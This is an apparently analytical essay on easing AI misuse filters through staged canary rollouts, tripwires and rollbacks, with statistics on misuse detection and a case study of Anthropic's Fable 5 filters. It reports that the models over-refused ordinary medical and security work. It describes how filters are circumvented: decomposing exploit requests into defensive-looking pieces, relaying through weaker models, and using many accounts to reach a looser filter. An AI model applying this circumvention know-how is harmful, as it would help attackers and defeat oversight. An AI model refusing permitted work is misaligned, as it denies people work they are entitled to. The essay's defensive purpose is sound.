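# Easing AI misuse filters in reversible stages, with alarms for renewed abuse

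## Misuse filters, and what quiet traffic fails to show

AI companies use misuse safeguards to stop or discourage people from using their models for harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. One of the most important is the classifier, or filter, a smaller AI system that scores requests and answers for likely harm and can block them. Filters also block harmless work by doctors and security engineers, so companies want to ease them when they look stricter than they need to be. A long period with little visible abuse does not by itself show that easing a filter is safe, because the filter may be what kept abusers away, and they could return once the company eases it. One answer is to ease the filter in stages that the company can reverse, and to set alarms for renewed abuse before the first stage begins.

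### How a request passes through the safeguards

The innermost safeguard is the model's own training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, then use human or AI judgements of its answers as a reward signal. This training changes how the model tends to respond but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so some adversarial prompts still get an answer. It can also overshoot, making the model decline ordinary medical questions. The threshold for refusal can vary by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model was trained to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

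In an older design, one classifier reads the request and another reads the answer in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced that pair with a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the request. Running a strong classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a lighter one screens everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. At an illustrative billion exchanges a week, that would be 500,000 blocks instead of 3.8 million.

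Some companies use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers a blocked request instead of the user getting a refusal. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer most of the blocked requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A fallback reduces the harm of a mistaken block because an honest user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, while an attacker gets only what the weaker model could have provided anyway.

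The remaining layers work after the conversation. Developers can search stored logs for patterns that real-time filters miss. The Frontier Model Forum lists possible responses to what they find, from ending a session or sending it to a human reviewer to calling the police in severe cases. Developers can also ban the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. Those bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, so the total does not measure dangerous misuse. A separate analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Neither figure counts attackers, because one person can run thousands of accounts and people whom the filter deterred from trying do not appear in the logs.

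### Where the filter draws its line

A classifier can err by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting through a harmful one (a false negative). Both errors are hard to avoid because so much knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a filter that blocked all work on toxins would have blocked that research.

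The overlap is even larger in cybersecurity, because a defender looking for security flaws in a company's software does much the same work as an intruder. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes and sets a different aim for each on Fable 5.

| Class | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
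| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably an error |

The blocks in the third row are mostly deliberate. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), calls these probably harmless but blocked requests a safety margin. A larger margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but annoys more honest users. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more routine coding and debugging requests.

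A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. With a wide margin, some jailbreaks can therefore succeed without doing any damage.

Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant, but a filter can make success difficult. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find universal jailbreaks. The testers found four against the older classifiers, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own account, and one against the newer design, which took 100 hours. The two systems did not receive equal amounts of testing, and a single success is weak evidence about an average. Still, the effort needed to get through matters more here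 than whether anyone can, because that effort makes people give up or never start.

### Two explanations for the same quiet log

A would-be attacker might value a successful attack at $10,000. With the strict filter on, he puts his chance of success at 1% and the cost of trying (time, accounts, the risk of exposure) at $500. His expected gain is $100, less than the cost, so he stays away. When the company eases the filter, his chance rises to 10% and his cost falls to $200. His expected gain is now $1,000, more than the cost, so he tries. These figures are invented, but in general attempts depend on the filter, because changing it changes what attackers can expect to gain or spend by trying. We can call that change an incentive shift. How quickly attackers respond to one depends on how they learn about the new setting.

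If a company runs its filter for a year and reviewers confirm no attacks, it may be that nobody wants to misuse the model, or that 1,000 people do and the filter deters all of them.

| | Confirmed attacks, filter on | Attacks after easing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants to | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 people deterred | 0 | Up to 1,000 people trying |

Under both explanations, a quiet year has probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each hypothesis. Here the ratio is 1 divided by 1, so somebody who started at 50:50 stays at 50:50, however many quiet years pass. But the two explanations lead to completely different predictions about what happens after the change, which is the one thing the company wants to know.

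Real deterrence is less complete than this. Suppose that under the second explanation somebody careless tries anyway, and reviewers confirm 0.1 attempts a week on average. The chance of 52 weeks with no confirmed attempts is then e to the power −5.2, about 0.6%, so a quiet year would all but rule the explanation out. If the average is 0.01 attempts a week, the chance of a quiet year is 59%, and the same observer's belief in the second explanation falls only from 50% to 37%. The company can therefore learn something from a quiet log if it knows how often deterrence fails, but it generally can't find that out without changing the filter.

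Anthropic's September threat report (2026) is a real log of this kind. It describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved had used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models, which are more capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), that case was distillation, in which somebody covertly extracts a model's abilities to train a rival.

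Deterrence and a lack of interest among attackers could explain the record on Fable 5 equally well. Limited availability could also explain it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, suspended it three days later because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, so the public had it for only about two of the nine months. Attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough. The Next Web relays cases in which single operators completed breaches within two to three hours.

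The record does make clear that some people want to misuse Claude. In biology, Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. How many would-be attackers the strict filter is turning away remains an open question, because the log doesn't record it.

Even counting the known cases takes judgement, because a company first has to decide what it will call an attack. The same threat report contains five biology cases involving working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm. One was a request for help with a grant application, and Anthropic could not tell whether the research had a military purpose.

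### How much a count of zero allows

Even if attackers ignored the filter entirely, a count of zero could hide a higher rate of misuse than people tend to assume. Surgeons met this problem in the 1990s, when some reported no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

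If each case has probability *p* of producing an event, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good once *n* exceeds 30.

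If reviewers at a chat service examine 10 million conversations and find no attacks, the upper bound on the attack rate is 3 divided by 10 million, or 0.3 per million conversations. If the service handles a billion conversations a week, there could still be about 300 attacks a week. To lower the bound to one attack a week, the company would have to examine 3 billion conversations, or three weeks of all its traffic, and find no attacks.

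The figure of 300 also depends on reviewers recognising every attack in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing reports of harm from medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, whenever a study finds zero events. If reviewers recognise only one attack in five, the bound rises fivefold, to 1,500 a week. Coverage also matters. *Missing data as data* compares two cities where nobody has reported a burglary. The zero is far more convincing in the city where 99% of residents report that they had no burglary than in the one where only 10% do.

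Detection can also fail without anybody noticing, and the log may then show little abuse even while abuse continues. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not spotted earlier, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk after the fact.

According to O'Reilly's textbook *Statistics for Business*, the rule requires independent cases with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Conversations aren't independent, because attacks arrive in campaigns. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI lab Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts within ten days, which for most purposes would count as one actor. Counting customers therefore makes more sense than counting conversations.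 If the 10 million conversations came from 200,000 customers, the relevant *n* is 200,000, and the bound becomes 15 attackers per million customers, though each attacker could run many conversations.

Easing the filter breaks the requirement of constant probability. The bound of 300 a week applies to the rate while the strict filter is on. If attacks multiply by a factor *k* after the change, the bound on the new rate is 300 × *k*. With no shift in incentives, *k* is 1. In the example of the 1,000 deterred people, the rate rises from zero, so no finite *k* can describe the change. More quiet traffic under the strict filter lowers the 300 but gives no information about *k*. The company can learn *k* only by easing the filter for some users or by finding evidence about attackers from outside its own traffic.

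### Why companies ease filters anyway

Keeping a strict filter in place out of caution also does harm, every day, to people with good reasons for asking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It later set out to restore ordinary uses such as interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and supporting health professionals in clinical tasks. The company acknowledged that even after this change, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

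In cybersecurity, misuse filters also block some work that improves safety. The blocked category of high-risk dual use includes the authorised break-in tests that organisations use to find their own weaknesses. Anthropic accepts the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. If that is right, a filter that stops this work leaves vulnerabilities open for someone else who may find them, and a company that counts only the attacks it prevented will overrate its filter.

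Broad filters are also often temporary by design. Anthropic says that without its broad biology filter, it would have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise one. It reports that it has since narrowed its filters for biology, in August 2026, and for cybersecurity, in September with the follow-up model Fable 5.1. A company that sells access to its best model has a commercial motive to ease filters, since it gains little when a weaker model answers. That is a reason to put the conditions for easing in writing before commercial pressure builds.

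None of this shows that any particular filter is too strict. If a single missed request could help somebody build a biological weapon, it may be acceptable to frustrate a great many students and doctors. But the company could justify never easing a filter only by giving that frustration no weight, and easing one because its log is quiet would mean assuming that *k* is 1.

### The design, in the order in which its parts operate

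The staged design is an attempt to learn *k* at a tolerable price. Its parts operate in roughly this order:

1. The company runs a red-team bounty: it pays outsiders to demonstrate ways past the current filter and past the proposed looser one. Their results show how much harder or easier an attack becomes, whether or not any real attacker has turned up.

2. It sets tripwires. Each is a measured value, fixed before the change, that triggers a fixed response when the traffic crosses it.

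3. It eases the filter for a small part of its users or traffic, and widens the change only if the measurements allow. Engineers call this a canary rollout. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice for releasing new models, with a small group first and the general public last. A variant is trusted access, in which only users whose identity and purpose the company has checked get the looser filter.

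4. Meanwhile the old, stricter classifier goes on scoring the same traffic without blocking anything. This shadow scoring lets the company see which requests the old setting would have stopped, and whether their number or character is changing.

5. It repeats the bounty on the eased system, since people keep finding new jailbreaks and a result from before the change goes out of date.

6. If a measurement crosses a tripwire, the company restores the stricter setting, which is a rollback. The harm that gets through in the meantime depends on the detection delay, the time between the start of new abuse and the alarm, and on how long the rollback itself takes.

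## What can be eased, and how much

How fast a company can undo an easing depends on what it changed. A filter has at least four settings: the topics it covers, the score at which it fires, what happens when it fires, and which users it applies to. Changing any of them can make the filter less strict, and users may not be able to tell which one changed.

### The settings of a filter

The topics come from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. Developers use the rules to produce examples of forbidden and permitted requests, then train the classifier on them. To permit questions about blood tests, a company therefore has to edit the rules, produce new examples and retrain the classifier, which takes time. In June 2026 Anthropic needed up to 18 days to review the Amazon researchers' report and train a classifier against their technique.

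The score at which the filter fires is quicker to change. The classifier scores each exchange, and the company sets the threshold. Moving it is a configuration change that needs no training. A two-stage filter, such as the one that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for Fable 5.1, has more than one threshold. Making the first-stage probe less sensitive would ease the filter even if the second stage stayed the same, because exchanges that the probe lets pass never reach the second stage.

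When the filter fires, the company can refuse, fall back to a weaker model or only flag the conversation for later review. Switching to a fallback model that is better at biology gives people whose requests the filter catches better answers, even if the classifier stays the same. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.55, close to the 0.59 scored by Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic says, however, that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability, and Opus models have their own biology safeguards.

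Flagging alone does not stop a model from giving a harmful answer. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a flagging system that has run since June 2026. After answering, Claude writes a short hidden assessment of whether the conversation involved harm. On Fable 5, these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any harm that both missed. Moving a topic from "block" to "flag only" makes most sense where an attacker needs many conversations, because the company can ban the account partway through, and little sense where one answer could do the damage.

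A company also chooses whether to tell users when a safeguard has fired. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against using the model to develop frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Visible safeguards are fairer to honest users, but they show an attacker which attempts failed. Anthropic's automated attack test accounts for this by telling the attacking model when the filter blocks it and letting it return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

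The filter can be looser for some users, as in the access programmes for vetted professionals. Some users can also get a model's results without being able to prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if people receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert, because they cannot steer the model towards something else.

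Outside the filter, a company can change the system prompt, which is the standing instructions it gives the main model. In tests reported in the system card for Fable 5.1, graders judged 5.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests to be harmful when it ran without a system prompt or the production filters. With the prompt that Anthropic uses on its own chat site, the figure was 0.5%, though the model went from declining none of the harmless test requests to declining 0.34%. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. Still, a few paragraphs of text removed about nine-tenths of the failures, and anyone who can edit that text can undo the reduction.

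| What changes | How the company eases it | How it goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | Rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier | Switch to the old classifier if it still fits the model; otherwise retrain |
| Score at which the filter fires | Configuration | Configuration |
| Response: refuse, fall back or flag | Configuration | Configuration |
| Users covered | Configuration, after any checks on the users | Configuration |
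| System prompt | Edit the text | Restore the old text |
| The main model's own refusals | Retrain the main model | Return to the old model or retrain |

As a qualification to the first row, a company that keeps its old classifier can usually switch back to it as fast as it can change a threshold, even if the new one took weeks to build. But the old classifier may stop working when the main model changes. For example, a probe trained on Fable 5's internal activations probably won't work on Fable 5.1 without retraining. So a company that eases its rules and upgrades its model on the same day may have no strict filter to return to unless it also trains one for the new model.

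### A better classifier or a looser one

Suppose a service receives a million harmless biology requests and 1,000 harmful ones each week. Its filter blocks 20,000 of the harmless requests and misses 10 of the harmful ones, or 1%. After an update, it blocks only 3,000 harmless requests, 85% fewer. The company could have achieved this in two very different ways.

A simple model shows why. Assume that the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of harmful requests follow a curve of the same width with mean *d*. The distance *d* describes how well the classifier tells the two apart. The filter fires above a threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then:

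- the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks is 1 − Φ(*t*);
- the share of harmful requests that it misses is Φ(*t* − *d*).

Blocking 2% of harmless requests means *t* is 2.05. Missing 1% of harmful ones means *t* − *d* is −2.33, so *d* is 4.38. To cut false positives to 0.3%, the company has to raise *t* to 2.75. If it does nothing else, *t* − *d* becomes −1.63, and the filter misses about 5% of harmful requests. To keep misses at 1%, it needs a classifier with a *d* of 5.07.

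| | *t* | *d* | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 2.05 | 4.38 | 20,000 | 10 (1%) |
| Looser threshold | 2.75 | 4.38 | 3,000 | About 50 (5%) |
| Better classifier | 2.75 | 5.07 | 3,000 | 10 (1%) |

Honest users see the same improvement with the looser threshold as with the better classifier. The company's total count of blocks, which includes blocked harmful requests, is also nearly the same, falling by 81.2% with the looser threshold and 81.0% with the better classifier. To tell the two apart, the company has to run requests it knows to be harmful through both filters and count the misses.

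A fivefold increase in misses helps an attacker more if they keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would get at least one past the old filter 10% of the time and past the looser one 40% of the time. In practice, attackers learn from each failure and rephrase, so attempts aren't independent and requests tend to score lower than test-set examples. The real miss rate for a determined attacker is therefore probably higher than the measured one in every row.

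A company can also reduce false positives by changing its definition of harm. If it decides that looking for security flaws is acceptable, every earlier block of such a request becomes a false positive, and letting one through no longer counts as a miss. The miss rate can stay at 1% while the model answers many requests it used to refuse. This may be a good policy decision, but a miss rate measured only against the new rules would not show it. Measuring the new filter against the old rules as well would show how much the company has chosen to let through.

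### Biology on Fable 5

Outside testers could measure how broad the launch filter was. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models on a mix of economically useful tasks, found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8% of them, mostly science questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

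Anthropic announced a narrower filter on 7 August 2026, about two months after the launch. Over several weeks it had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, so that the classifier would learn to allow them. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still flagged harmful content and dual-use research biology. In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design.

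The change combined a better classifier with a smaller safety margin. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dual-use region. Both reduce false positives, but the smaller margin also gives up some protection.

In the announcement, Anthropic gives no miss rate for either filter and says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on the content it should block. "Generally" could describe a filter that misses 1% or 5% of that content, so outsiders can't tell from the 85% figure how much protection Anthropic gave up, if any. Anthropic may well have measured this, since checking the classifier on harmful content was one of its steps.

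The meaning of the 85% also changed. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In the September announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two versions are close if nearly all the original fallbacks came from such requests, which is plausible for a filter that blocked almost everything. But only the second version is a claim about false positives, because the first would also improve if the filter started missing harmful requests.

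### Finding flaws without building exploits

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a looser cybersecurity filter. Users could now ask the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might use. The filter still blocked requests to build exploits, programs that take advantage of these flaws. It also blocked searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship commercial software.

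The important change in Anthropic's four categories of cyber use was to move work out of high-risk dual use. In July, Anthropic divided vulnerability finding by difficulty. Flaws that other widely available models could find were low-risk, and flaws they could not easily find were high-risk. In September, it divided the work by what the user has.

| Category | Fable 5, July 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
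|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (malware, data theft, hiding from security software) | Block | Block |
| High-risk dual use (exploits, break-in tests, finding flaws that other models can't easily find) | Block | Block, except for finding flaws in source code |
| Low-risk dual use (scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find) | Allow many requests, block a large fraction | Still cautious, but allow finding flaws in source code |
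| Benign (secure coding, patching, responding to break-ins) | Allow, with mistaken blocks | Allow, with fewer mistaken blocks |

Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. A classifier can check for source code more easily than it can judge whether another model could have found the same flaw. The test works less well for open-source software, where everybody has the code. With its safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials on about 830 entry points in open-source projects. The system card's cybersecurity chapter mentions no exception for flaws that only an expert could find. In October, Anthropic described the permitted use as finding vulnerabilities in "owned" source code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions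 for verified defenders* (2026). A filter that reads only the conversation can do little to check who owns the code.

The change therefore depends heavily on the line between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and there are good reasons to draw the line there. A defender needs to know about a flaw to fix it, but often doesn't need a working attack. A strong model can also go from finding a flaw to exploiting it very quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. If Fable 5.1 finds the flaw and refuses to write the exploit, an attacker still has to write it or get it from another model.

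Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by splitting the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and having a weaker model supply the dangerous step. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. That is plausible for old, documented flaws, but less reassuring for a new flaw that only the stronger model can find.

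Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber filter. In the same announcement, it also describes this as 60% fewer false positives and attributes part of the drop to the new permission to find vulnerabilities. The figure therefore combines the effects of a rule change and a more precise classifier. The system card separately reports that the filter blocks less defensive coding, which the old rules already permitted. This suggests that the classifier itself improved.

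The 60% cut is relative to the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which Anthropic had made stricter at the end of June. As a hypothetical example, if the June change had raised interventions from 100 to 150 per thousand sessions, a 60% cut would bring them to 60, which is only 40% below the launch level. A company that tightens a filter and later eases it can therefore report a larger easing than its users have experienced since launch.

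### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic published more about misses in cybersecurity than in biology. The system card includes a test of recall, the share of harmful examples that the filter flags, covering both prohibited and high-risk requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they caught essentially everything in it, but its description omits the number of examples. By the rule of three, catching all of 60 examples would still be consistent with a miss rate of 5%, and ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 examples with no misses.

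For vulnerability finding, Anthropic took real requests that its monitoring probes had flagged and had a language model grade them as defensive or harmful. Real requests are more informative than invented ones, but the sample excluded any that the probes missed. The result may therefore be too favourable, particularly for disguised requests.

Anthropic also ran its automated attacker against both models, allowing up to 400 calls per task. The tasks included building ransomware and exploiting known flaws, and Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5. This is the most useful published comparison for judging an eased filter, because the attacker adapts to the filter. However, the test covers only what the new rules still forbid, so it can't show what people might do with the vulnerabilities they are now allowed to look for.

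According to the card, Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The chapter on chemical and biological risk covers the model's capabilities in detail but gives no miss rate for the filter. Neither that chapter, the cybersecurity chapter, nor the August announcement describes stages for introducing the looser filters or measurements that would lead Anthropic to restore the stricter ones. Anthropic does list "rapid-response options for jailbreaks" among its protections against biological misuse, so it has some means of reacting. It may also have unpublished plans for stages and reversals.

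Anthropic published the stages of a restriction it announced with Fable 5.1. To make the model's abilities harder to copy, it stopped new accounts from editing certain parts of earlier conversations. Existing accounts could continue for the time being, and the restriction would extend to everyone with later models. The company said it wanted to minimise disruption to customers. The same method would work for easing filters, but the disruption to watch for would be new abuse.

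Some customers received a second relaxation at the same time. From September, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not keep their conversations. This was to last until Anthropic had readied its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and searches it there for misuse. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta and could flag misuse spread across many requests. For nearly three months, some customers could have both a looser cyber filter and no stored conversations that Anthropic could search. These established businesses are probably unlikely attackers, but somebody who stole one of their accounts would have had the same advantages.

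## Easing the filter for a limited group of users first

If a company eases its filter for everyone at once, a wrong guess about *k*, the factor by which attacks multiply after the change, affects all its traffic. If it starts with a small group, it can measure what happens and may limit the damage from a wrong guess. Software engineers release new code this way, but only part of their method carries over to misuse filters because attackers behave differently from bugs.

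### How engineers run a canary

The name comes from coal mines, where miners took canaries underground because gas affects the birds sooner than people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The engineers work in this order:

1. They send a small share of traffic to the new version. This share is the canary. The rest stays on the old version and is the control.
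2. They measure the two groups separately over the same period. In Google's example, the new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary gets 5% of the traffic. Across the whole service the error rate is only 1%, which could pass for noise. In the canary alone it is 20%.
3. If the canary does much worse than the control, they restore the old version.
4. If the two look alike, they enlarge the canary. Google advises starting small and watching for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then adding subtler measurements at later stages.

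The control group matters because usage changes over time. If an engineer compares Monday's figures with those from the weekend before the change, the result will also include the usual difference between Mondays and weekends. A newly published jailbreak could increase attacks on a misuse filter in both groups, and a company with no control group might blame the increase on its own change. Google recommends setting absolute limits as well as comparing the groups, because a bad canary can harm the control group and both may get worse together.

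Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Anthropic's September release introduced a new model and a looser cyber filter on the same day, so any later rise in misuse could have come from either.

### An attacker is not a bug

Easing a misuse filter for 1% of users could cause more than 1% of the harm of easing it for everyone, because attackers look for the weaker version and use it as much as they can. What they get from it, such as a working exploit, is just as dangerous to people outside the group. Software bugs are different because they affect whoever happens to run into them. Google can therefore treat the damage from a bug as proportional to the traffic exposed, so a 1% canary release does about 1% of the damage of a full release.

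They can also improve their odds of getting in by opening more accounts. If the company assigns 1% of accounts to the canary at random, somebody with *m* accounts has at least one in it with probability 1 − 0.99ᵐ, which is 10% for ten accounts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, about 54 would have had the looser filter. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, so this number is realistic for a well-funded group. Assigning each conversation separately would be worse, because a single account could keep starting new conversations until one got the looser filter.

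The company can make this harder by assigning whole organisations, or all accounts that share a payment method, to one group. It can also limit the canary to accounts that existed before the trial. Anthropic applied its restriction on editing earlier conversations to new accounts first, but when easing a filter it makes sense to start with older accounts. Attackers can still buy or steal old accounts, and results from old accounts are weaker evidence of how new customers will behave.

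Attacks can also take longer than bugs to appear. For slow computing jobs, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. By the same logic, a one-week canary can't reveal an attack that takes three weeks to prepare.

A company can't take back an answer that helped somebody build a weapon the way it can undo a bad software release. Google's model of the damage from a canary release covers failed requests, and a footnote explicitly leaves out incidents such as data leaks, which are much closer to a harmful answer than failed requests are.

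### How many cases a canary can detect

Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a week and one in a million is misuse. A 1% canary contains 10 million conversations, so the company should expect 10 cases of misuse a week in the canary if the rate stays the same. The control group, the other 99%, should contain about 990 cases, enough to estimate the normal rate to within about 6%.

The weekly count of misuse cases in the canary group will vary by chance. If cases are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With an average of λ cases a week, the probability of exactly *x* cases is λ^x · e^(−λ) / x!. When λ is 10, an alarm set at 16 cases would go off in about 5% of weeks. It would go off in about 84% of weeks if misuse doubled, but in only 43% if misuse rose by 50%.

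This assumes that the company detects every case. If it detects only half, λ is 5 before a doubling and 10 after it. An alarm left at 16 would catch the doubling 5% of the time. Lowering the alarm to 10 would raise that to only 54%. To get back to 84%, the company has to double the size of the canary or run it for two weeks.

| Misuse rate before the change | Share detected | Expected cases, before and after doubling | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the doubling |
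|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | All | 10 → 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 1 per million | Half | 5 → 10 | 16 | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 per million | Half | 5 → 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 1 per 100 million | All | 0.1 → 0.2 | 2 | 0.5% | 2% |

The last row, where the company would expect one case in ten weeks, is probably closer to the most dangerous kinds of misuse. If misuse doubled, the company would expect one case in five weeks, and no alarm can reliably tell the two rates apart within a week. To expect 10 cases, the company would need a billion conversations in the canary, which means running it for 100 weeks or giving everybody the looser filter for one week.

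A canary can still detect a very large increase in rare misuse. If the rate rises a hundredfold, λ goes from 0.1 to 10, and an alarm set at two cases is practically certain to go off, but a tenfold rise would trigger it only 26% of the time. A week without an alarm is therefore decent evidence against a very large increase, provided attackers knew they had something to exploit, but very weak evidence against a moderate one.

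Attackers who make many attempts weaken the test further, because cases from the same attacker are not independent. Suppose the same 10 cases come from an average of two attackers with five conversations each. An alarm set at 16 cases goes off whenever four or more attackers turn up, which happens by chance in 14% of weeks. If the average number of attackers doubles, the alarm goes off in only 57% of weeks.

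Both groups also need the same detector and the same review, because unequal detection can produce a false result. Worried reviewers will look harder at the canary. If they find all the misuse there but only half of it in the control, the canary will appear to have twice as much misuse even if the true rates are equal. If the company instead counts the filter's own flags, the canary will appear better than it is, because the looser filter flags fewer of the same requests.

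### Attackers who move, and attackers who do not know

Comparing a canary with a control works only if the groups don't influence each other. Google describes a simple case in which they do, where a user's first request goes to the new version, the answer changes what the user asks next, and the second request goes to the old version. Attackers can make one group influence the other much more than this.

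In the example above, there are 1,000 cases of misuse a week, 10 in the canary and 990 in the control. Suppose attackers discover which accounts have the looser filter and move 50 of their conversations there. The canary now has 60 cases and the control 940. The rate in the canary has risen sixfold, though total misuse hasn't changed. A company that projected the sixfold rise onto a full release would greatly overestimate the resulting misuse.

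The leak can also hide a real increase in misuse. If somebody uses a canary account to find a method that also gets past the strict filter, misuse rises in the control group too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

More seriously, attackers may not respond to the canary at all. The would-be attacker from the earlier example expected to gain $100 at a cost of $500 under the strict filter, and $1,000 at a cost of $200 under the looser one. If he knows that a share *s* of accounts has the looser filter but can't tell whether his is one of them, his expected gain is 100 + 900*s* dollars and his expected cost is 500 − 300*s* dollars.

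With a 1% canary, the attacker expects to gain $109 and spend $497, so he doesn't attack. He breaks even when *s*, the share of users with the eased filter, reaches one third. If the company widens the trial from 1% to 10% to 50%, he waits until the third stage to start. If 1,000 people reason as he does, they all start at that stage. In general, a small random canary changes an attacker's expected gain very little unless he can find out which group he is in.

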